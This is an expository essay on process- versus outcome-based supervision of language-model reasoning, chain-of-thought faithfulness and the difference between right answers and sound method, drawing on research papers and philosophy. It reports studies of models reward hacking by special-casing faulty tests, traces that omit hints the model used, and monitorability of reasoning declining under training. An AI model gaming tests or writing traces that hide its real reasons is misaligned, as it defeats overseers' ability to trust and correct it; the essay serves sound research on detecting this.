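*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind team used GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. For outcome supervision, a model wrote its own solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. For process supervision, it imitated solutions written by people, and in some versions also learned from people's judgements of individual steps.

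Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer came with at least one mistake in the working. They called the second measure trace error and left wrong answers out of it because those are easy to catch without reading the working.

The basic outcome-trained model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the basic process-trained model 22.3%, although the outcome-trained model needed much less human labelling. The two differed more in their reasoning than in their final answers. The table shows three of the stronger versions, which each wrote 96 solutions to a problem and used a reward model, a model trained to score solutions, to choose between them.

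| What the model trained on | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its final answers were right | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from a reward model that had learned from final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then scores from a reward model that had learned from step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The trace error rates are rough estimates, because the two people who checked each solution often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both people found it, and rises to 22.8% if it counts when either did. Under the same two rules, the 3.8% becomes 0.5% and 7.1%.

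The middle row is surprising because that reward model was trained without labels showing which steps were correct. It learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Yet its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the correctness of the final answers. In primary-school arithmetic, a mistake seldom leads to the right answer, so spotting mistakes is probably a good way to predict a wrong one. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this set of problems.

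The next year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from a team at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder problems. The team used the MATH dataset and models based on GPT-4, and people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The team trained only the reward models, not the model that wrote the solutions. That model wrote many solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and a computer checked the final answer. The best reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

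Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models on recent science and mathematics exams, having them choose among 100 solutions to each question. The model trained on individual steps picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers. The most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

These two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome-trained one saw about ten times as many solutions, while the step labels concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. For a fairer test, the team used their large step-trained model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Some were trained to predict whether the final answer matched the reference, some to predict the large model's judgement of the whole solution, and some to predict its judgement of each step. Each then chose from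 500 solutions per problem. The step-trained reward models did best at every amount of training data.

Training on a verdict about the whole solution also worked better than training on the answer check. So process supervision seems to help both because reading the working exposes right answers reached by bad reasoning and because marking the steps shows where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues prefer the whole-solution verdict as their example of outcome supervision, because it is closer to what developers would have on tasks where bad reasoning rarely gives a right answer. But a judge has to read the working to give that verdict, so it isn't based only on the result.

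### Defending process supervision with results

Lightman and colleagues supported grading each step of a model's reasoning by counting how many of the step grader's picks had the right answer. Their argument is what Herbert Feigl called a vindication, which justifies a method by showing that it serves an aim. It isn't circular, because an answer key determined which picks were right. If the step grader had marked its own picks, the test would have been like checking a fuel gauge against its own reading.

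The argument works only for people who want right answers. It is less useful to a tutor who wants sound explanations, since a solution like Model A's would count as a success. Uesato and colleagues measured trace error, which matters to the tutor, but a developer who wants only right answers can ignore it. Neither study gives both the tutor and the developer a reason to grade steps.

Another method could also overturn this defence by producing more right answers. Like the evidence for consistency checks on forecasts, the defence comes from questions with known answers, where grading the steps is least necessary. Results even helped to produce the step labels, because the labellers could see the reference answer and the team checked final answers to find convincing wrong solutions.

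Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only on choosing between finished solutions. Training a model to score higher is a harder test of the reward model, because training can find and reinforce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reasoned at length before answering, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the proper places, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

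For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared them with each other:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training reinforces or discourages each attempt as a whole according to its advantage, so it would reinforce the wrong steps in a solution like Model A's along with the right answer. DeepSeek relied on right answers coming from good reasoning more often than from flawed reasoning.

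On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking.

DeepSeek avoided learned graders on reasoning tasks, whether they graded final results or steps, because models tend to exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining the graders takes a lot of computing power. DeepSeek was therefore choosing a fixed rule over a learned model as much as results over reasoning. The two choices go together in practice, because a simple rule can check a number but usually can't check free-form argument. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds that DeepSeek gave up on step graders partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

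DeepSeek also suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back, much as an expert overseer would have stopped AlphaGo from learning Move 37. Labelling every step also takes several times as much work as labelling the answer, since solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025).

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. On tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used learned graders, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

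Rewarding checkable answers has since become the usual way to train models to reason. Researchers who also want to grade the steps now have to show they can do it without making the answers worse.

### Fluent steps that lead to wrong answers

A step grader can give a high score to a solution that goes wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model looking for the largest possible value of this fraction, where all four numbers are positive:

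(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Its argument was tidy and used plausible inequalities. The step grader gave the argument 0.736 out of 1.

If training adds this score to the reward, a fluent wrong answer earns a large bonus. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues remove most of it by comparing wrong solutions only with each other. The wrong attempts at this problem had an average step score of 0.643, so the new bonus was:

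0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093

The bonuses of all the wrong attempts at a problem now add up to zero, while right attempts keep their full step scores. The step grader can still rank the wrong attempts. This is most useful on a hard problem that the model never solves, where a reward for final answers is the same for every attempt.

They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three versions in the table made eight attempts at each training problem. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the same source as the training problems, and AMC 2023 is a school mathematics competition.

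| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 68.4% | 48.8% |
| Final answers plus raw step scores | 67.8% | 54.0% |
| Final answers plus adjusted step scores | 74.9% | 59.0% |

The raw step scores made almost no difference on MATH-500 and helped on AMC 2023, while the adjustment helped on both. The adjustment was less clearly useful for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. With that model, the method did best on three of six tests, but training on answers alone did better on the other three, including AMC 2023, where it scored 66% to the method's 57%. The step grader also had 7 billion parameters, so the small model was learning from a much larger one. Running the grader takes extra computation, which the comparison leaves out.

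A model can also learn to score higher with a step grader without reasoning any better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* warns of long-winded steps that add nothing, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of steps that sound right but are wrong.

Something like this may have happened in an experiment that Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a very small model on GSM8K, rewarding it for the share of its steps that matched calculations in the reference solution and penalizing solutions that ran much too long. Judged by results, this model did much better, reaching 63.7% accuracy compared with 53.8% for the same model rewarded only for final answers.

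However, the reasoning got worse. Palandye and colleagues examined the reasoning on 45 questions and found it logically valid 22% of the time with step rewards and 40% with answer rewards. These figures come from their paper's results section, though its abstract reports the reverse. The step-rewarded model wrote longer solutions and often contradicted itself. Matching numbers in a reference solution is a poor test of whether an argument is coherent, as Model A's score of 2 from such a grader suggests.

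A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer reward gave valid working 60% of the time and an accuracy of 61.1%. Reversing the proportions gave an accuracy of 49.3%, lower than with either reward alone. Validity was measured on 45 questions, so the differences in it are only a few solutions and are weaker evidence than the accuracies, which come from 1,319 questions.

### Checking the steps by program

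Developers can avoid a learned grader if the reasoning consists of claims that a computer can check. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, did this with chess. They first trained models on 10,000 examples of analysis in a fixed format. For each of several possible moves, the model writes whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, and the chance of winning. It then names the best move. A program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess and the calculations of a strong chess engine.

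The reward in the next stage was:

R = format score + move score + λ × (weighted average of the claim scores)

The number λ sets how much the reasoning counts. The weights shift during training towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong, so that it doesn't earn most of its reward from easy ones. For comparison, Kim and colleagues also trained models without the claim scores. One model, a version of Meta's Llama that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gave these results:

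| | Found the best move | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the format | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| Then rewarded for moves only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| Then rewarded for moves and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% |

After training on moves alone, the model was much better at chess but contradicted its own analysis about two times in three. Its estimates of the chance of winning also became less than half as accurate. A second model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern more mildly. Its moves matched its analysis 96% of the time at first, 72% after training on moves alone, and 98% after training on moves and claims.

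The result was similar on GSM8K. Training a small model on final answers raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that agreed with the model's own working fell from 82% to 62%. When the reward also covered arithmetic and agreement, accuracy was 76.3% and the share of answers that agreed was 89%.

This is good evidence that training on answers can improve the answers while damaging the reasoning. Rewarding accurate, consistent claims led to more of them, which is less surprising. Kim and colleagues also had three language models rate the chess reasoning from 1 to 5, comparing models that were equally good at finding the best move. The Llama model scored 3.3 with claim rewards and 2.3 when trained on moves alone, without first learning the format. Some of that gap may come from the clear format, since the ratings covered clarity and fluency.

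Checking the claims barely improved the moves, so by the test that Lightman and colleagues used, there is almost no reason to do it. It is worth doing only if somebody wants to use the analysis, for example to learn chess or to find out why a program failed. The written analysis can help explain a failure only if it had something to do with the choice of move.

The method also works only in subjects where a program can check the claims. Chess engines and calculators make this easy, but nothing similar exists for most legal or medical arguments.

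### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Bad reasoning that leads to honest answers in training might still lead to dishonest ones later. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, August 2025) describes a case of this. The researchers trained a model only on honest solutions, and it cheated more than before.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was given simple programming problems, each with some tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a program meant to find the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 might have to return 20 to pass. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case specially, which counted as cheating.

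The experiment had three stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant special treatment for the wrong one. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. The researchers took ten attempts at each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any cheating that remained. A language model did the first check. The researchers then looked through the solutions and removed two or three cheats it had missed, which left 146 examples.
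3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the reasoning, but deleted the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

They then tested the model on new problems of the same kind. It cheated significantly more often than before training. When they trained on the same examples but kept the instruction, it cheated less often than before.

The honest programs often came with suspicious reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, the model was supposed to find the largest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the first number instead, and said it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote a program that correctly returned the largest. A judge of results approved this example, though a judge of reasoning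 would probably have rejected it.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues considered another explanation, called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't seem to express it. This normally requires both models to have started from the same base, so they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

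They also reported that models trained on honest solutions without the instruction cheated nearly as much as models trained in the ordinary way on only cheating solutions. One reader thought this comparison was misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction. A model trained that way may mainly learn to cheat when told to.

The authors saw the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They do not find it surprising that deleting the instruction pushed the model towards cheating. A reader pointed out that developers already use the same trick to make a model behave as if it had been given a helpful instruction. The authors were surprised, however, that the push outweighed 146 examples of honest behaviour.

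The researchers worry that any training that makes a model think more about cheating could make it cheat more, however well the grader detects cheats. Training on final answers might do this, since it reinforces everything in a successful attempt. But this experiment trained the model to imitate selected examples rather than to earn rewards, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in training like DeepSeek's.

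The selection of examples might also matter. One reader suggested that filtering out cheats leaves mostly problems on which cheating is difficult, so the model learns to talk about cheating when it can't cheat. Choosing from ten attempts at each problem reduces this bias, because the model usually solves even a tempting problem honestly at least once. The reader predicted that also removing the examples that mention an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in the other models.

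Several readers asked for a simpler control, training on the programs alone without the reasoning. The authors agreed it would be valuable but had not run it. If the extra cheating disappeared, the reasoning would be the likely cause, and grading it could help. If the cheating remained, something in the honest programs would be causing it, and a grader who read only the reasoning would miss it.

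## Whether written reasoning shows how a decision was made

After Kim and colleagues rewarded a chess model only for its moves, about two-thirds of the moves contradicted the analysis it had just written, so the analysis did not determine those moves. Even if a move had matched the analysis, that would not have shown that the analysis produced it, because a model could choose a move first and then write an analysis to fit. Anyone who judges an agent by its reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was, but often has only the agent's own account of it.

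### Reasons people have, give and act on

Suppose a doctor looks at a scan that clearly shows a broken wrist. She believes the wrist is broken, but only because of a hunch she had when the patient walked in, and she would believe it whatever the scan showed. When the patient asks how she knows, she points to the scan. The scan is a reason she has and the reason she gives, but she acts on the hunch. Her diagnosis is right and her notes look perfect, but she may also put a cast on the next patient, whose scan shows no break.

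Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) uses this relation to distinguish justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones. If a doctor has good enough evidence for a belief, the belief is justifiable, but she isn't justified in holding it until she connects it to that evidence.

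The connection is hard to define. Some causes of a belief aren't reasons for holding it, so the obvious answer, that the reason has to cause the belief, is incomplete. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Alvin Plantinga's example of someone who is so rattled at seeing Sylvia that they drop their tea, scald their leg and come to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief but isn't their reason for holding it.

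Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists several alternatives. One is that people base a belief on a reason if they would tend to revise or drop the belief after losing the reason. On this account, the doctor does not base her diagnosis on the scan, because she would keep the diagnosis without it. Another is that people base a belief on the reasons they would give if asked to defend it, so the doctor does base her diagnosis on the scan. This second account makes it very easy to find out someone's reasons, but it is little help to a hospital that wants to know what she will do with the next patient.

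Keith Lehrer used the example of a superstitious lawyer to test whether the cause of a belief matters at all. The lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the lawyer believes the client is innocent of the eighth because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves it, and sees that the proof works. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome the lawyer's wish to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught, so only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed because he found it intuitively wrong to call a belief held only because of the cards justified, let alone knowledge.

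### How well people know their own reasons

The doctor might sincerely think that she relied on the scan. In their review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't tell what influenced their judgements, and that they explain those judgements by working out what would plausibly have influenced them.

In one study, researchers set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

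Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the question about position was irrelevant. Shoppers who look along a row from left to right and keep preferring the latest pair will end up choosing the last one. Position then affects the choice only through a judgement about quality, which is what the shoppers were asked for. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues similarly that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This is a reasonable defence of the shoppers, who may have reported their thoughts accurately, but a shop owner who asked them why one pair sells best would still learn nothing about position.

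Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies avoids part of this objection, because they asked about a specific memory. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight pairs like this one, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

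Some of those explanations may well have been true. About 20% of students gave the expected answer, and if 10% would have given it anyway, the word pair caused only about half of those answers. But nobody, including the students, could tell which half. When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the words had probably affected them. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the word pair could have influenced.

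Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at choosing them, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Their theory also says that people can give accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

A more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), found that people know a good deal about how they make ordinary choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which varied in nine ways, such as size or traffic noise. They then reported how much weight they had given to each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision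 scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to guess the weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. If people only worked out their reasons from plausible theories and their own behaviour, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested, the observers should have done about as well as the participants. But the participants knew in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and all nine features were plainly visible. They may have been as unaware as the stocking shoppers of any effect of position, such as whether a home appeared on the left or the right of the screen.

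### The hint test

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment that resembles the standard test for language models. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said the swinging cord had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, instead described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

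Maier first showed some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one hadn't. So even the people who correctly named the real hint may have been guessing what had helped them.

Researchers call a language model's reasoning trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to observe directly inside the model, so researchers look for inconsistent behaviour instead. For example, a model might argue for "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and argue for "yes" again when the question swaps the two rivers.

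The most common test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its trace mentions the hint.

A model may switch to the hinted answer by chance, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When given a hint toward one option, it switches to that option on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. That is about 20 chance switches per option, so the hint probably caused only about 180 of the 200. If the trace mentions the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 45/180, or 25%.

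Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, from a professor's opinion to a message saying that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it in its trace 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. Both rates were lower on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set. Training a model on final answers made it mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones.

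At rates like these, a trace that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Claude used a hint. If Claude's traces mention a hint 25% of the time when it uses one and never otherwise, a trace with no mention should lower that estimate only to 43% (0.75/1.75). A mention is much stronger evidence that the model used the hint, because on these assumptions it never appears otherwise. A trace that omits the hint may still be true, because the model may have had several grounds for its answer and written down only some of them.

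Results vary with the model and the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length before answering. That test used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. Other work the paper reviews indicates that faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is laid out, so a single percentage can't describe a model's faithfulness in general.

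### When a model has to write to think

Most adults can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,729 × 863. Someone who writes out the working for 7 × 8 may already have known the answer, but if they couldn't have done the long multiplication without writing it out, the working was part of how they got the answer.

Defenders of reading traces make the same point about models. The hint test uses hints that a model can follow without writing anything, so it may be a poor guide to tasks that need long reasoning. Researchers at the evaluator METR argued this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, 2025). When they made hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the traces nearly always showed it doing so.

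The low rates on graduate-level questions don't count against this defence, which is about tasks that are hard for the model even with all the help it has. A hard question becomes easy once somebody has supplied the answer, and the model needs no more written reasoning to copy the answer B on a physics question than on a spelling question.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by changing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If researchers change a digit halfway through a long multiplication and the final answer changes to match, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model either corrected the mistake or didn't need the step. The test resembles the philosopher Kevin McCain's causal account of the basing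 relation, in which, roughly, a belief is based on a reason only if changing the reason would change the belief.

The defence covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models built from better text predictors did better, and some changes to a model's internal design also helped. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence of the link with text prediction and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures. Better text prediction is also one of the main ways models become more capable, so developers are unlikely to give it up. OpenAI cautions that how well models do without written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how well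 an overseer can use the reasoning they do write.

Training a model against the content of its trace can also make the trace less informative. At the end of 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI expected traces to become less useful for catching such behaviour as models became more intelligent.

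Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output, without a monitor or labels. The method helped with three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring. In models with undamaged traces, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the trace more relevant to the final answer. But the reward doesn't require the trace to cause the output. The doctor's notes about the scan would predict her diagnosis very well even if she had relied on a hunch, as long as her hunches and her scans agreed.

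### A trace as an argument and as a report

Lehrer's lawyer can present the complicated argument in court, and if it is sound, the jury should acquit and doesn't need to know about the cards. Similarly, a reader can check a model's proof line by line, and a valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model guessed the conclusion first. An unfaithful trace is therefore as good as a faithful one for establishing a conclusion, provided the reader can check every step. But a line such as "I ran the tests and they passed" reports something the model did, so the reader has to trust it or run the tests again.

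A law firm deciding whether to hire the lawyer does need to know about the cards, since they will determine what the lawyer believes about the next client. Predicting what a model will do from its trace likewise requires some stable connection between the trace and the model's behaviour, though the trace doesn't have to be a complete record. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. This makes sense even at the rates in the hint test, because a trace that sets out a plan to delete someone's files is a good reason to stop the model, even though an innocent trace is only weak evidence that the model will behave well.

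In training, rewarding better written steps should improve how a model solves problems if it uses those steps to reach its answer. Otherwise, the reward may only teach it to write better arguments for answers it reaches in some other way. Better arguments may be enough for tutoring, but they don't assure a developer that the model will do well on a task where nobody reads them.

Blame depends on motive, and a sound argument may not reveal the motive behind a decision. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans, and the model's trace for a rejected applicant lists a low income and large debts. Those may be good grounds. But if the model rejected the applicant because of their postcode, the bank can't use the trace to rebut a charge of discrimination, just as the doctor's scan isn't evidence that she relied on it. The bank could check by resubmitting many applications with only the postcode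 changed. Nisbett and Wilson similarly discovered the effect of the word pairs by comparing the answers of students who had memorised them with those of students who hadn't.

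## Right answers by the wrong method in capability tests

Different methods usually lead to different behaviour somewhere, so changing only the postcode on a loan application can expose a model that relies on postcodes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that no such test would expose. It would reply to anything typed to it as sensibly as a person would, yet Block argued that it had no intelligence at all.

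### The machine that looks up its replies

Alan Turing had proposed judging a computer by whether people could tell its typed conversation from a human being's. Block's machine passes an hour-long test of this kind from memory:

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
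2. The judge types a sentence, A.
3. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, types the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in this way.

Block imagines a machine that can reply sensibly to anything. It would be intelligent if intelligence were just that capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

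An opponent could say that Block is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. When people learn this, they stop thinking Jones is a genius, without changing what they mean by "genius".

Psychologism does not have to favour human brains. Block says that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently. He rules out only one kind of processing.

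McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks where the table came from. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind and we agreed it was intelligent. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could in principle turn it into a table that gave the same replies, without anybody writing them. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the program. This is a good answer to Block's remark about the programmers, but Block also argues in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by accident, because its processing is so simple. The remaining disagreement is about whether computation done in advance counts towards intelligence. A student who works out every answer the night before an exam and memorises them has done the thinking before the exam.

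The most obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation. Speech carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of conversations to store by about 100,000. A bigger memory therefore adds very little time, and signals take longer to cross it. Even with the densest storage Shieber could imagine, the machine would run out of replies after about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic memory would last less than six seconds.

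Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's example shows that passing the Turing test isn't the same as being intelligent. Shieber's calculation shows that anything that really passed an hour-long test would be doing more than looking up replies, so passing could still be excellent evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2006) had already suggested treating the test as statistical evidence instead of logical proof.

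A model can easily memorise the answers to a test of 500 fixed questions if they appear in its training text, because 500 answers fit on a few sheets of paper.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to language models. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can still perform badly by panicking.

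*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 is perfect up to that point but can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A system that has learned a general way to multiply can answer both kinds of question. For Millière and Rathkopf, the method has to be general, but it doesn't have to resemble a human one. They call the refusal to credit an unfamiliar method "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the mistake people would make about Block's Martians.

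One network can contain both a table of memorised answers and a general method. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which a small network learned a general procedure for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until further training removed them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys the evidence on larger models and concludes, with some qualifications, that they do more than memorise and repeat common patterns.

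Testers can also underestimate a model. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

"Ideal conditions" are hard to define, though. When a model solves harder problems because it can write for longer, a tester has to decide whether the extra writing removes an obstacle or adds a new ability. Block faced a similar question when an objector pointed out that people, unlike his machine, could in principle converse for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. He replied that anyone who says which limits to ignore is already describing the mechanisms inside. A claim about competence therefore includes some claim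 about method, even if a test score is the only evidence for it.

### What counts as a shortcut

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often language models get science and mathematics questions right without using the skill being tested. They call this "solution hacking". A solution is a hack, or shortcut, if its final answer is correct but an essential step replaces the targeted skill with a strategy that experts in the subject wouldn't accept as a way of using it. A valid method that differs from the reference solution doesn't count as a hack. The team works at Alibaba, which makes one of the models in the study.

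They turn this definition into three questions:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test?
- Does it bypass the skill, or is it a legitimate way of using it?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess fits some of the conditions?

Testing a candidate answer can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, checked that this was 81% metal, and stopped. This was a shortcut because the model never worked out the figures for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), so its reasoning hadn't excluded them. In a similar problem, a model tested iron legitimately. It first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then checked iron against every condition and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

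Grading each step wouldn't reliably catch shortcuts, because every step of a shortcut can be correct. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with right answers, it passed 15% of the shortcuts and reported errors in 53% of the clean solutions.

### How well the detector works

Ren and colleagues used a panel of three language models to find shortcuts. The models read each solution without seeing the reference answer and decided by majority vote. No model judged its own work, so a solution written by one of the three counted as a shortcut only if the other two agreed that it was.

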